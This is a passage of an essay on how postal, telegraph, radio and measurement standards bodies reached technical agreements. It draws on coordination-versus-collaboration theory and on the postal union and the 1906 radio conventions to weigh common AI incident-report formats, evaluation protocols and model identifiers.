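# What postal, telecommunications, internet and measurement standards bodies teach about agreeing on AI safety specifications

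## Specifications, treaties and two kinds of agreement problem

Since the second half of the nineteenth century, governments that agreed on little else have agreed on technical rules for sending telegrams, delivering foreign mail, using the radio spectrum and comparing measurements. Internet engineers later reached similar agreements with almost no government participation. This history bears on whether states that will not sign a security treaty on artificial intelligence (AI) could still agree on a report form, a test procedure or a numbering scheme.

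A security treaty is a binding agreement between states that limits dangerous activities or weapons, usually with some means of verification. The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) between the United States and the Soviet Union led to agreements of this kind, which capped nuclear missile forces in the 1970s. A specification is only a written technical description, precise enough that two parties who follow it separately get compatible results. For example, a paper mill and a printer maker can each work from the dimensions of an A4 sheet, and the paper will fit the printer. A specification becomes a standard when a recognised body approves it and publishes it for common use. Standards bodies draft, approve and maintain standards, and their members may be states, national institutes, firms or individuals.

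Most standards serve interoperability, the ability of separately built or run systems to work together. Some need a registry, a maintained list of assigned unique names or numbers and what each refers to. Others need conformity assessment, which uses testing, inspection or certification to show that a product or laboratory meets the standard. Under mutual recognition, one country accepts the test results or certificates that another country issues.

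Much of this work gets little attention from voters, ministers or journalists, so specialists can settle it among themselves. This makes agreement easier, but attention can grow quickly once a technical question involves large sums of money or national security.

### Four bodies and three candidate specifications

The Universal Postal Union, founded in 1874, sets the rules under which national postal services accept and deliver one another's mail. Its members are states, which also use it to agree on how much one postal service owes another for delivering its letters.

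The International Telecommunication Union began in 1865 with the telegraph and now deals with telephone networks, radio frequencies and satellite orbits. Its members are states too, although companies do much of the technical drafting.

The Internet Engineering Task Force, which first met in 1986, publishes specifications that computers use to exchange data across the internet. Engineers take part as individuals, and no government has a vote.

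The Metre Convention of 1875 created the International Bureau of Weights and Measures, which coordinates the world's measurement system. National laboratories compare their measurements through the bureau so that a kilogram in one country matches a kilogram in another.

For AI, the candidates are equally dry. An incident report is a structured record of an event in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm, or behaved dangerously. With a common format, an official in Japan could read a Brazilian report on a chatbot's dangerous medical advice and find the date, the system and the severity in the expected places. An evaluation protocol is the full set of instructions for testing an AI model, including tasks, tools, settings, number of attempts and scoring. Following the same protocol lets two laboratories compare their scores on, say, a test of hacking skill. Otherwise, a laboratory that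 allows ten attempts per task will usually report a higher score than one that allows a single attempt. A model identifier is a name, number or cryptographic fingerprint for one version of an AI model or one AI agent. A regulator who reads that a model failed a safety test could use the identifier to check whether a local hospital runs that version or a later one.

None of these specifications would by itself oblige a state to give up a weapon, a product or a line of research, but states can still fail to agree on them for quite different reasons.

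### Coordination and collaboration

The political scientist Arthur Stein set out the main distinction in an article, *Coordination and collaboration* (1982), which reappeared with slight changes in his book *Why Nations Cooperate* (1990). He asked why states that look after themselves and have no government above them would ever give up deciding alone. He answered that they do so when separate decisions would leave them all with a result they dislike, which happens in two ways.

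In a coordination problem, each party wants to do what the others do, so once they agree, they have little reason to break the agreement. The simplest case is traffic, where drivers want to avoid a collision and it matters little whether everyone keeps left or everyone keeps right. Stein's international examples include the common railway gauge of Western Europe and the use of English in air traffic control. International Civil Aviation Organization rules require each control centre to have enough English speakers on duty to direct foreign pilots who do not know the local language. A pilot who never leaves French airspace can manage with French alone, and a Mexican pilot may speak Spanish to Madrid, but English is always available if the pilot and controller share no other language.

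In a collaboration problem, everyone is better off if all comply, but each party can gain by defecting, so an agreement needs monitoring or penalties. The standard model is the prisoners' dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does. Stein put arms control in this category, along with overfishing and the International Coffee Agreement, under which countries divided up the coffee market.

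The practical difference between coordination and collaboration agreements is how parties break them. A railway company that lays track of its own gauge strands its own trains at the border. The harm is immediate and nobody has to retaliate, which is what Stein meant by calling such arrangements self-enforcing. A state that departs from a coordination agreement therefore does so openly, usually to push the others towards a rule it prefers. A state that breaks a collaboration agreement, such as one on arms, gains from the breach and has a strong reason to hide it. Negotiators of collaboration agreements therefore have to define cheating, make sure that others can observe it, and set up procedures for checking.

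Duncan Snidal made a similar point in *Coordination versus Prisoners' Dilemma* (1985), objecting that scholars habitually treated the prisoners' dilemma as the only problem of cooperation. Snidal compared it with the coordination game while varying the number of players, their choices, the number of rounds and the distribution of power. The two games had different implications for how formal, stable and adaptable an institution would be, and for the role a dominant state would play in it. Snidal offered the coordination model as a supplement to the prisoners' dilemma, not a replacement.

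### Two worked examples

Suppose 20 states are considering a common format for incident reports. Adopting it costs a state 15 units for software, translation and training. The state gains 2 units for every other state that adopts, because each adopter adds reports that the rest can read without conversion. A state that stays out nets 0. A state that adopts along with *k* others nets 2*k* − 15, which is −1 with seven others and +1 with eight. A state therefore benefits from adopting only if at least eight others do. If all 20 adopt, each nets 2 × 19 − 15 = 23.

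This game has two stable outcomes. If no state has adopted the specification, none will adopt it alone, because doing so would lose it 15. If every state has adopted it, none will leave, because leaving would lose it 23, so no inspector is needed. The only difficulty is getting from the first outcome to the second. Nine states can do this by joining together, because each then has eight partners and gains 1, and the tenth state to join gains 3.

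Suppose the same 20 states must decide whether to disclose their AI incidents to one another. A state that discloses loses 5 through embarrassment, legal exposure and hints to rivals, while each of the other 19 gains 1 by learning from the mistake. If *k* other states disclose, a state gets *k* − 5 if it discloses and *k* if it keeps quiet. Keeping quiet is better by 5 whatever the others do, so all 20 keep quiet and get nothing, although each would get 19 − 5 = 14 if all disclosed.

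| Other states taking part | Adopt the format | Stay out | Disclose | Stay silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −15 | 0 | −5 | 0 |
| 7 | −1 | 0 | 2 | 7 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 8 |
| 19 | 23 | 0 | 14 | 19 |

Full participation holds in the format game because 23 is more than 0, but it unravels in the disclosure game because 19 is more than 14.

States can escape the disclosure trap in several ways, each of which requires something that the format game does not. One is to punish silence. A penalty of more than 5 is enough if it is certain, but it must exceed 10 if the other states detect only half of all silences, and 50 if they detect one in ten.

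They can also rely on repetition. The political scientist Fearon (1998) explains in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* that states that deal with each other repeatedly can keep a bargain by threatening to retaliate. For example, each superpower might spare the other's spy satellites for fear of losing its own. If the other 19 states would stop disclosing for good after a single lapse, the silent state gains 5 in the year of the lapse and loses 14 in every later year. Disclosing is then the better choice for any state that values a unit next year at more than 5/19, or about 26 percent, of a unit now. This condition is easy to meet, provided that the others notice the lapse. With incidents they may not, because a state that conceals its accidents files nothing, just like a state that had none.

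Alternatively, states that file reports can change the game by sharing them only with other states that file. A state that stays silent then earns nothing, while one that files earns *k* − 5, so filing is the better choice once six others file. This turns the disclosure problem into a coordination problem, with a lower threshold than the format problem had. *Earth stewardship*, an article on environmental policy, describes the same change for climate agreements, in which the temptation to defect shrinks if each nation prefers to do its part whenever most others do. It cites the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer as a precedent, whose parties secured wide participation partly by threatening to restrict trade with countries that stayed outside. Incident reports would still need some checking, because a state could file its trivial incidents to keep its access and withhold the serious ones.

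### Standards that everyone wants on different terms

The format example involved only one format. Real negotiators usually have several to choose from, and the choice favours some states over others. Krasner (1991), in *Global Communications and National Power: Life on the Pareto Frontier*, examined broadcasting, the radio spectrum, telecommunications and satellite observation of the earth. He concluded that states in these fields agreed on what they wanted to avoid but quarrelled over which workable arrangement to adopt, and that cheating and poor information were not the main obstacle. The Pareto frontier is the set of arrangements from which no party can gain without another losing.

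Suppose instead that ten of the 20 states already keep records that resemble format A, so that adopting A costs them 10 and adopting its rival, format B, costs them 20. For the other ten, the costs are reversed. If everyone settles on A, the states in the A camp net 28 each and those in the B camp net 18. If each camp keeps to its own format, every state has only nine partners and nets 8. Either common format is therefore better for every state than a split, so the camp that loses the argument will still comply afterwards. But each state nets 10 more if its preferred format is chosen, and may hold out for a long time to get it.

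Krasner argued that power settles such contests. Before the 1970s the allocation of radio spectrum caused little conflict, because states mainly wanted to avoid interference, and the same was true of telecommunications before the 1980s. New technologies then changed interests and bargaining strength, and the arrangements changed as a result. In broadcasting and satellite observation, where power was very unequal and states disagreed on basic principles, no common rules emerged and the stronger states did as they pleased. Krasner thought institutions were useful, since all parties would have been worse off without them, but he argued that the distribution of power explains the institutions' terms better than the search for an efficient solution does.

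Stein had seen the same possibility and called it "coordination for the powerful". A rule that Cadillacs always cross a junction before Volkswagens prevents collisions. So does a rule that the car on the right goes first, but it gives each driver priority some of the time. A standards body can similarly copy the strongest party's practice or look for a rule that spreads the advantage.

Fearon made a broader objection to sorting international issues into coordination and collaboration. In nearly every field, he argued, states face both problems in sequence, because they must first bargain over the terms of a deal and then enforce it. Only a very few agreements, such as air traffic guidelines, more or less enforce themselves. Fearon also found that the longer states expect an agreement to last, the easier it is to enforce, since cheats have more future benefits to lose. But a longer agreement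 also makes the terms worth more, which gives each state a reason to delay in the hope of a better deal. Snidal had raised this possibility for coordination games, as Fearon notes, but expected the overall stability of coordination to outweigh it in most cases. States could be expected to haggle over a reporting format that may last for decades.

Fearon's objection is a good reason not to apply the distinction to whole subjects, with telecommunications on one side and weapons on the other. But it doesn't rule out applying the distinction to each clause of a proposed agreement, by asking whether a party would gain from secretly breaking that clause.

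### The form of a report and the duty to file it

By that test, the format of an incident report is mostly a coordination problem. No government gains by secretly writing its dates in a different order or using a private scale of severity, because that would only make its own reports harder to use. The duty to file reports is a collaboration problem, because a government that conceals a failure avoids embarrassment and can still read everyone else's reports.

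The word "mostly" covers two complications. First, states will prefer different formats, for the reasons Krasner gave. Second, a format can impose duties, and the more it demands, the less it resembles a railway gauge. If the form has a compulsory field for the security flaw that an attacker exploited, whoever accepts the form also agrees to reveal the flaw, and negotiators who would resist that obligation will resist the field.

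Both halves of the problem appear in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026), which deals with frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The paper treats preparation for AI failures as a public good. The benefits spread across society, while the burden falls on whoever slows development or pays for standby capacity, so each actor is tempted to leave the work to others. The paper also points to the International Atomic Energy Agency's standard vocabulary for classifying nuclear incidents, which lets people in different organisations interpret an event quickly without arguing over terms during a crisis. The vocabulary helps those who are willing to talk, but it doesn't reduce the temptation to leave the work to others.

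Mengesha's own proposal splits the same way. AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file plans with a public registry, in a standard, comparable form, stating what they would do if particular disasters began. To get them to file good plans and act on them, Mengesha adds separate incentives, such as eligibility for public contracts and bonds that a company forfeits if it fails to act. The scheme is untested, and Mengesha warns that AI harms lack the clear boundaries of a reactor accident or a disease outbreak, which makes even a shared vocabulary harder to write.

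In testing and identification, agreeing on a method also doesn't oblige anyone to use it. Laboratories can agree on how to run a test without any developer having to submit a model or publish a bad score, and engineers can agree on how to construct an identifier that nobody is required to attach.

A problem can also change from one type to the other, and Stein gives radio as an example. While frequencies were plentiful, states took free ones, registered them and avoided interference. As the number of states grew and the bands filled up, some newcomers could not broadcast. They came to prefer a jammed channel to exclusion, hoping the other broadcaster would give way, and they called for planned allocation. The same could happen to an AI specification even if its text stayed the same. Developers may readily adopt a model identifier used only for record-keeping, then look for ways around it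 once governments use it to decide which models may cross a border.

### Whether technical agreement spreads

Some advocates of technical cooperation have hoped for much more than compatible forms. The best-known example is functionalism, which the political scientist David Mitrany set out in a 1943 pamphlet, *A Working Peace System*. In *From the Private to the Public and Back Again*, Rosenboim (2013) recounts that Mitrany thought the League of Nations had failed because it rested on legal pacts, which its members were more willing to sacrifice to their immediate interests than to enforce. Many of his contemporaries wanted a federation of states, but Mitrany expected a federation to reproduce the faults of the state on a larger scale.

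Mitrany proposed to begin with practical needs such as transport or currency exchange. Each need would have its own international agency, whose authority would come from its function and be limited to it. States would remain sovereign, but a growing number of agencies would take over tasks that crossed borders, and would in time "make frontiers meaningless". He drew on examples including the Tennessee Valley Authority, an American public agency for regional development, and the multinational company Unilever, which he advised on international affairs. Later theorists of European integration, notably Ernst Haas, developed the idea that cooperation in one sector creates pressure for cooperation in the next.

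The standard objection is that cooperation stops spreading where interests conflict. Hoffmann (1966), in *Obstinate or Obsolete*, used Western Europe as evidence, writing shortly after Charles de Gaulle's government withdrew from European Community meetings in the "empty chair" crisis of 1965. Hoffmann argued that European states would reluctantly give up some control over trade and agriculture, which he called low politics, in exchange for clear material benefits. But they kept control of foreign policy, national security and the use of force, which he called high politics.

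Frontier AI falls on both sides of Hoffmann's line, since the same model may answer customers' letters and find weaknesses in a foreign power's networks. It would be rash to expect agreement on a report form to lead by itself to agreement on limits, but a common form is useful even if states never agree on anything else. In the worked example, it is worth 23 units to each of the 20 states.

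## The postal union and what states gave up to join it

The post was one of the first services to replace separate deals between pairs of countries with a single agreement among many. Before 1874, a letter going abroad travelled under whatever treaties its own country had signed. Each treaty set its own postage, weight bands and division of the revenue, and any third country charged separately for carrying the letter across its territory. The price of sending a letter to the same destination could therefore vary by route. Linking every pair among 21 countries would have taken 210 treaties.

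Japan still relied on such treaties until it joined the union in 1877. Its postal agreement with the United States had special terms for a single sea crossing, between Japan and Shanghai, where the Americans ran a postal agency. A letter from Shanghai to Japan cost six cents per half ounce, a newspaper two cents, and other printed matter two cents for every two ounces. Each post kept the postage it collected on this mail, so the two did not need to keep accounts with each other for it.

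### The Treaty of Bern

The treaty that founded the union is dated 9 October 1874. *Treaty Concerning the Formation of a General Postal Union*, an English text in "The World and Japan" Database, lists 21 parties, including Germany, Russia, Turkey, Egypt and the United States. France signed only in May 1875, on conditions that the others accepted, and the treaty took effect that July. In 1878 the members renamed their organisation the Universal Postal Union (UPU).

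Article 1 made the members "a single postal territory" for exchanging correspondence. One practical result was a common price of 25 centimes for a prepaid letter of up to 15 grams to any destination in the union. Members could temporarily choose any rate from 20 to 32 centimes to suit their own currencies. They could also add up to half the standard rate for sea voyages of more than 300 nautical miles. Postcards cost half as much as letters.

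The treaty also guaranteed freedom of transit, so members had to let one another's mail cross their territory. The sending post paid the transit country 2 francs per kilogram of letters, or up to 4 francs if the crossing was longer than 750 kilometres. For a 15-gram letter, this was 3 centimes of the 25 centimes in postage, or up to 6 for a long crossing. To avoid weighing every bag, the posts recorded the transit mail for two weeks and based their payments on the result until one of them asked for a new count. These rules did not cover two long routes, the Indian mail and the American railways between New York and San Francisco.

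Under Article 9, each administration kept all the postage it collected, as the American and Japanese posts did at Shanghai. Posts did not pay each other for delivering foreign letters. This saved a great deal of bookkeeping, and it was fair as long as each country sent about as much mail as it received.

The members also set up a small permanent bureau and shared its costs. Its staff collected and published postal information, circulated proposals for new rules and helped with the transit accounts. They could give an opinion on a dispute if the parties asked, but they could not give members orders. If two members disagreed about what the treaty meant, each chose an uninvolved member as arbitrator.

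### Why joining was cheap

A state that joined the postal union could no longer price foreign letters as it liked, take a share of the postage on arriving mail, or obstruct mail passing through. Its older postal treaties lapsed where they conflicted with the union's treaty. These were real concessions, especially for a country that earned money from transit.

But Article 14 did not change domestic postal law. A government could still set its own domestic letter rates and decide how to run its post offices. It could form a closer union with its neighbours and refuse to deliver newspapers and other printed matter that broke its publishing laws. After the first three years, it could leave the union on one year's notice.

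Most mail is domestic. The world's posts handle 225 billion domestic letters and similar items a year, against 1.5 billion international ones (UPU, 2025). The balance was surely different in 1874, but then too the treaty left the larger part of the business under national control.

A member of the postal union had little reason to leave, since it would have had to go back to negotiating with one country at a time. In this respect the union solved a coordination problem. Transit payments were the main exception, because a transit country gained if the recorded weight of the mail was too high. For these payments, the treaty had detailed rules for measuring the mail and demanding a recount.

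### Rules that change at different speeds

Governments signed the 1874 treaty but let their postal administrations write the detailed regulations and change them by common consent. The modern union has several layers of rules, which the UPU's *Overview of the Acts of the Union* sets out.

| Act | What it covers | Who amends it | Record of changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constitution | The basic rules of the union | Congress | Adopted in 1964; eleven amending protocols by 2023 |
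| General Regulations | How the union's bodies work | Congress | Adopted in 2012; four amending protocols by 2023 |
| Universal Postal Convention | The main rules for letters and parcels | Congress | Current text adopted in 2021; amended in 2023 |
| Convention Regulations | Detailed rules for applying the convention | Postal Operations Council | Amended at seven sessions from 2022 to early 2025 |

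Each member country has one vote in Congress, the meeting of all members, according to the General Regulations as published by Likumi.lv, a Latvian legislation database. An earlier version, in the Irish Treaty Series' *General Regulations of the Universal Postal Union* (2009), requires a congress within four years of the end of the year in which the last one met. Members can also call an extraordinary congress if two-thirds of them agree, according to Post & Parcel's *Getting to grips with international postal rates* (2019).

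The Postal Operations Council, a smaller body that oversees how the mail is run, has been amending the Convention Regulations about twice a year. These regulations bind all member countries, so members take on new obligations between congresses. They can tolerate this because the council works within a convention they approved, and because most of its changes are too technical to attract ministers' attention. Separate agreements cover optional services, such as postal payments, and bind only the countries that join them.

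### Thirteen characters on a parcel

Some of the most detailed rules are in technical standards that the regulations refer to. One of these, S10, specifies the identifier printed under the barcode on a registered letter or an international parcel. Posts already needed to track registered letters under the 1874 treaty. If one disappeared, the administration in whose territory it was last traced owed the sender 50 francs, so each post needed to show that it had handed the letter on.

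The UPU's *Identification of postal items* (2018) sets out the structure of the identifier on a postal item. Two letters show the type of service, such as RR for a registered letter or CP for a parcel. Eight digits form the serial number, a ninth is the check digit, and two more letters give the country under whose authority the post issued the identifier. Each country assigns one organisation to control the numbers, and nobody may reuse an identifier within 12 months. Posts in 192 countries can therefore issue identifiers without consulting one another, and no two items in transit will have the same one.

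The check digit reveals typing errors. For the serial number 47312482, the calculation multiplies each digit by a fixed weight:

| Digit | 4 | 7 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 8 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 9 | 7 |
| Product | 32 | 42 | 12 | 2 | 6 | 20 | 72 | 14 |

The products add up to 200. Dividing 200 by 11 leaves a remainder of 2, and 11 − 2 = 9, so the check digit is 9 and the full number is 473124829. If a clerk swaps the first two digits and types 743124829, the sum becomes 206, the remainder is 8 and the check digit should be 3. The typed number ends in 9, so the computer rejects it.

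Subtracting from 11 can also give 10 or 11, which do not fit in one digit, so the standard replaces 10 with 0 and 11 with 5. The second replacement lets a few errors through, because the subtraction can also give 5 directly. For example, the serial numbers 00000000 and 01000000 both have the check digit 5, so the check does not catch a clerk who confuses them.

The check digit doesn't prevent forgery, since anyone can calculate it. The country code shows who issued the number, not where the parcel was sent from. Swiss Post, for example, uses the Swiss code CH for items it sends from its offices in several other countries. Designers of identifiers for AI models face the same two issues.

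S10 has changed a good deal since its first version in 1996. According to the UPU's version history (2026), the union split it into five parts in 2004 and merged them again in 2009. The latest change, in May 2026, only added a range of codes for a proof-of-delivery service. In 2013 the union withdrew its own standards for country and airport codes and referred users to the lists of the International Organization for Standardization and the airlines' association, IATA (UPU, 2026).

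### Terminal dues and the American withdrawal notice

The rule that each postal service kept the postage it collected worked badly once mail between countries became unbalanced. Suppose country A sends 1,000 letters to country B and gets 100 back, all at 25 centimes. A's postal service collects 250 francs and delivers 100 letters, while B's collects 25 francs and delivers 1,000. In 1969 the union introduced terminal dues, which the sending country's postal service pays to the receiving country's for delivering the mail.

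Any such system needs a price, and members had different interests in setting it. The union sorted countries into groups, and postal services in developed countries paid more than those in developing ones. This attracted little outside attention until online shopping filled the letter post with small packets, many of them from China. In August 2018 President Trump complained in a memorandum that the rates did not cover American delivery costs and favoured foreign sellers over domestic ones and postal services over private carriers. Peter Navarro, the White House trade adviser, put the cost to the US Postal Service at about $500 million a year.

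In October 2018 the United States gave the required year's notice that it would leave the union, but offered to withdraw the notice if it got satisfactory terms. The members voted by post in June 2019 to hold an extraordinary congress, which opened in Geneva that September, weeks before the notice was due to expire.

The United States preferred to let all countries set their own rates at once. Members rejected this in a secret ballot by 78 votes to 57, with nine abstentions (CEP-Research, *UPU members reject US-backed option to shake up terminal dues*, 2019). The next day they approved a compromise without a vote. Countries that had received more than 75,000 tonnes of letter post in 2018 could declare their own rates from July 2020, with limits to protect developing countries that handle little mail (UPU, 2019). A second group of importing countries could follow in January 2021 (Supply Chain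 Dive, 2019). The United States was above the threshold and stayed in the union. China accepted the deal, although its postal officials expected to pay almost three times as much for deliveries abroad.

Krasner's account of power fits this outcome well. The United States could credibly threaten to leave because it received so much of the world's mail, and the compromise gave the largest importers the earliest date. But 57 countries had voted for the more radical option, so the United States was not alone in pressing for change. The dispute was also only about prices, so countries could settle it without renegotiating barcodes or the right of transit.

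### The parcel suspensions of 2025

The next disruption came from customs law, over which the union has no authority. Until 29 August 2025, parcels worth up to $800 entered the United States free of duty under the *de minimis* exemption. An executive order ended the exemption and required transport carriers, or other firms approved by US customs, to collect the duty. Airlines were unwilling or unable to collect it, and foreign posts had no working arrangements with the approved firms.

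Postal traffic to the United States was 81% lower on the day the rule took effect than a week earlier, according to the UPU's own electronic records (UPU, 2025). 88 postal operators suspended some or all services to the country. Some also stopped forwarding other countries' parcels there. Emirates Post, for example, refused transit items containing goods for the United States from 25 August, citing an article of the Convention Regulations (notice republished by UKP Worldwide, 2025). Under the union's own rules, a customs problem in the destination country thus overrode the freedom of transit that members had guaranteed in 1874.

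The union's staff wrote to the US secretary of state, according to Tech.co's *Parcel Traffic Falls By Over 80% As De Minimis Ends*, and worked on a technical remedy. By 5 September, postal operators could connect their counter software to a tool that calculated the duty for them to collect from the sender. The union also planned to build the tool into a customs platform that 176 operators already used. But on 3 October, traffic was still 70.7% below its level before the change, according to INKISH News' *UPU launches global customs solution*.

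Something similar happened in mid-2026, when the European Union introduced a three-euro duty on parcels worth up to 150 euros. The Canadian Press' *Canada Post pausing parcels to some EU countries over new customs rules* (2026) reported that Canada Post had stopped accepting mail and parcels for a dozen EU countries, including France and Germany. UPU figures in Arete News' *U.N. postal agency warns tariffs and conflict shrink global delivery routes* (2026) show that volume on a typical international route fell 9.8% in the year to July 2026, while total shipments rose 21.1%. Growth was therefore concentrated on a minority of routes, while many others lost traffic.

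Despite all this, the United States continued to take part in the union's technical work. In spring 2026 an American representative was co-chairing a committee of the Postal Operations Council. In the UPU's *Spring Postal Operations Council meetings focus on putting customers first*, the representative said the council was helping members cope with the new demands for customs data.

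## Telegraph, radio and the International Telecommunication Union

Nine years before the Treaty of Bern, 20 states signed a similar convention for the telegraph and founded what is now the International Telecommunication Union (ITU). The early international rules on ship radio are the closest historical parallel to an AI safety specification, because they made competing companies' equipment work together and set out what operators should do when a ship was sinking.

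### The telegraph convention of 1865

In the 1840s each country built its telegraph network with its own equipment, and the wires stopped at the border. At Strasbourg, a French operator wrote out each telegram bound for the Grand Duchy of Baden and handed it to a Baden colleague, who translated it and sent it to Kehl for retransmission. Prussia and Austria agreed in 1849 to link Berlin and Vienna, but the line could carry messages in only one direction at a time, so Austrian telegrams had priority on even days and Prussian ones on odd days.

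*Learning from Past Successes and Failures to Guide AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) presents the 1865 convention as an agreement reached before incompatible systems became entrenched. The history in ITU's *Paris, 1865* (2015) is more complicated. Prussia, Austria, Saxony and Bavaria had formed a telegraph union in 1850, and a year later its members decided to connect their lines directly and use the Morse apparatus on them. Five western states formed a second union in 1855 with nearly the same rules. The Paris conference merged the two systems, and only 11 of the convention's 63 articles were new. France did not invite Britain, because private companies still ran the British telegraphs.

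The French text of ITU's *Convention télégraphique internationale de Paris (1865) et Règlement de service international (1865)* adopted the Morse apparatus "provisionally" for international lines. It set office hours, an order of priority for messages and a uniform charge for each route between any two states, although a large state could have two price zones. The basic charge covered 20 words. Each further group of up to ten words added half the basic charge, so a telegram of 45 words cost two and a half times the basic charge. A word of more than seven syllables counted as two.

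The states also recognised everyone's right to use the international telegraph and promised to protect the secrecy of messages. But under Article 19 they could stop any private telegram that seemed dangerous to the state or contrary to its laws, public order or morals, provided they told the sender at once. Article 20 let a government suspend the service indefinitely if it notified the others. Private messages in cipher needed the consent of the states at both ends. The ITU's constitution still allows members to stop messages and suspend services.

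As in the postal union, specialists could change the details without a new treaty. The telegraph administrations could amend the service regulations at any time if they all agreed.

Faveri and colleagues argue that the First World War exposed the weakness of a system built on trust. Britain cut Germany's undersea cables, and in 1917 it intercepted the Zimmermann telegram, a secret German message sent over cables under British control. But the convention had never guaranteed wartime service, since any government could suspend it. Secrecy was a weaker point because a state could gain from reading other people's telegrams and hide that it was doing so. This made secrecy a collaboration problem, whereas the common code was a coordination problem, since a state that used the wrong code could not get its own messages through.

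### Marconi and the ships that would not answer

Radio gave ships their first means of communicating beyond the horizon. Guglielmo Marconi's company took an early lead. It often supplied the operators as well as the equipment, and it told them not to exchange messages with users of rival systems. *History of Communications-Electronics in the United States Navy* (Howeth, 1963) reproduces an American admiral's complaint about two incidents. In one, the steamer Vaterland refused to help a US government vessel that was searching for an abandoned ship adrift in the sea lanes. In the other, a Marconi station interfered when a storm-damaged government vessel tried to pass a message to a merchant ship.

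The obstacle to interconnection was mainly commercial rather than technical. The US Navy was using eight different systems on its ships and coastal stations and reported good results. Suppose that 80 ships carry Marconi equipment and 20 carry a rival's. If the two groups do not communicate, a shipowner joins a network of 80 by buying from Marconi or a network of 20 by buying from the rival. Compulsory interconnection puts everyone in a network of 100. All the ships are better off, but Marconi's company loses its best selling point, which was its larger network.

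The Marconi company had a serious argument against interconnection. John Griggs, president of its American branch and a former US attorney general, told a Senate committee in 1908 that interconnection would force the company to share its property without adequate compensation. He called it a partnership to which Marconi contributed everything and German manufacturers nothing. The company also argued that good service required uniform equipment and methods.

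Britain already dominated the world's telegraph cables, and Germany saw a British radio monopoly as a military threat, according to an introduction to a reprint of North American Review's *The International Preliminary Conference to Formulate Regulations Governing Wireless Telegraphy* (1903).

### The Berlin conferences of 1903 and 1906

Germany invited eight other states to a preliminary conference in August 1903. The *Final Protocol, First International Radio Telegraphic Conference, Berlin, 1903* (1903) proposed that coastal stations should accept telegrams from ships whatever radio system the ships used, and should give priority to calls for help "unless practically impossible". Britain entered a general reservation. Italy objected that its contract with Marconi obliged it to keep the details of its installations secret.

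A full conference of 27 states followed in October 1906. The American ambassador's report, *Ambassador Tower to the Secretary of State* (Tower, 1906), describes a month of argument in which the United States and Germany pressed for interconnection. Britain and Italy resisted because their contracts with Marconi prohibited it. The British said they would fight the American proposal for communication between ships "tooth and nail", and the Italians admitted that they favoured it but could not vote for it.

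As a compromise, Britain then proposed requiring ships with different systems to exchange messages about saving life and property, but no others. The Americans refused. American officials later told the Senate that if the duty covered only emergencies, the receiving operator would still decide what counted as urgent. According to Howeth, the American delegates cared most about safety but based their arguments in Berlin on commercial advantage.

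The conference kept Britain and Italy in by dividing the obligations among several documents, which the U.S. Navy Department's *International Wireless Telegraph Convention* (1907) reprints:

| Obligation | Who accepted it | Way out |
|---|---|---|
| Coastal stations and ships exchange messages whatever their equipment | All 27 states | A state could exempt some coastal stations if others served the same area; 18 states gave up this right |
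| Ships exchange messages with one another whatever their equipment | 21 states, in a separate agreement | Britain, Italy, Japan, Mexico, Persia and Portugal did not sign |
| Every station gives absolute priority to distress calls | All 27 states, including for their naval and military stations | None |

Italy also postponed ratification until its Marconi contracts expired or it could renegotiate them. To protect new inventions, the delegates allowed systems that could not communicate with others, as long as the incompatibility was not deliberate.

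The service regulations contained most of what a radio operator needed to know. They assigned wavelengths of 300 and 600 metres to public messages and required each station to have its own three-letter call sign. An international bureau kept a registry of stations with their call signs, equipment and hours. A ship in distress was to send three dots, three dashes and three dots, the signal now known as SOS. Any station that heard it had to stop other traffic. It also had to reply, unless the ship had called a particular station. If a ship repeatedly broke the rules and its own government did nothing, other countries' coastal stations could refuse its messages.

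Britain ratified the convention on 30 June 1908, a day before it took effect, according to the UK Treaty Series' *International Radiotelegraphic Convention* (1909). The United States had fought hardest for interconnection but did not ratify it then. Marconi's American company and another radio firm opposed the convention in the Senate, and in early 1908 the Republican members agreed to leave it in committee and to reconsider if the companies refused to transmit distress signals. The Senate finally approved the convention on 3 April 1912, when the United States risked having no seat at the next conference, in London.

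### What the Titanic changed

Eleven days later the Titanic hit an iceberg, after receiving several ice warnings. Hersey (2012), in *All Stations—Distress*, explains that an operator had to get the captain's receipt for any navigational warning that began with the prefix MSG. A warning from the steamer Mesaba began only with "Ice Report", and one from the Californian also lacked the prefix. The Titanic's operators were busy with a backlog of passenger telegrams, which paid for the radio service.

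The Californian was only a few miles from the Titanic, but its sole operator had gone off duty before the first distress call. The Carpathia, much farther off, heard the call partly by luck and rescued more than 700 people. Its only operator had stayed at work after his shift ended, as a commentator quoted in GG Archives' *Marconi & the Titanic* pointed out. The Californian needed someone listening that night. A stricter duty to interconnect would not have helped, because all three ships carried Marconi equipment.

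The London conference opened in June 1912. Governments had planned it well before the Titanic sank, but the sinking influenced much of the discussion. Marconi's company had by then stopped refusing to communicate with rivals, and the delegates adopted free intercommunication without the earlier exceptions, as recorded in ITU's *International Radiotelegraph Conference (London, 1912)*. They also recommended laws requiring radio on certain classes of ship. *Wireless Telegraphy*, a news report from that July in Papers Past, mentions qualified operators and a backup power supply that could run the radio for six hours after the engines stopped.

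The dates suggest that some safety measures spread because they came with interoperability, and others because of a disaster. The distress signal, the common wavelengths and the priority for emergency calls were in force by 1908, before the Titanic was built. They cost little once ships could communicate, and every shipowner might need them. Even the Senate changed its position before the sinking. It took a disaster to make compulsory equipment, continuous watches and backup power politically possible. These duties cost shipowners money every day, and the commentator in GG Archives noted that they objected to paying for a second operator.

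This is one case, and the London conference might have tightened the rules anyway. But the division of labour lasted: the Safety of Life at Sea Convention, first adopted in 1914, requires ships to carry equipment and keep watch, while the radio regulations cover frequencies, procedures, operators' licences and technical standards. The AI equivalents would be a duty to watch for incidents and report them, and a common incident format. The format could come early, but the duty might take longer.

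### How the union makes rules now

States merged the telegraph and radio conventions in 1932, and the ITU took its present name. Today it produces two main kinds of technical rule. The Radio Regulations, which grew out of the 1906 service regulations, are a binding treaty on the use of frequencies and satellite orbits. Recommendations are voluntary standards for technologies such as video compression and network equipment. Companies help draft them in study groups, and the ITU approves them by a fast or a slower procedure.

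| Step | Radio Regulations | Recommendation, fast procedure | Recommendation, slower procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
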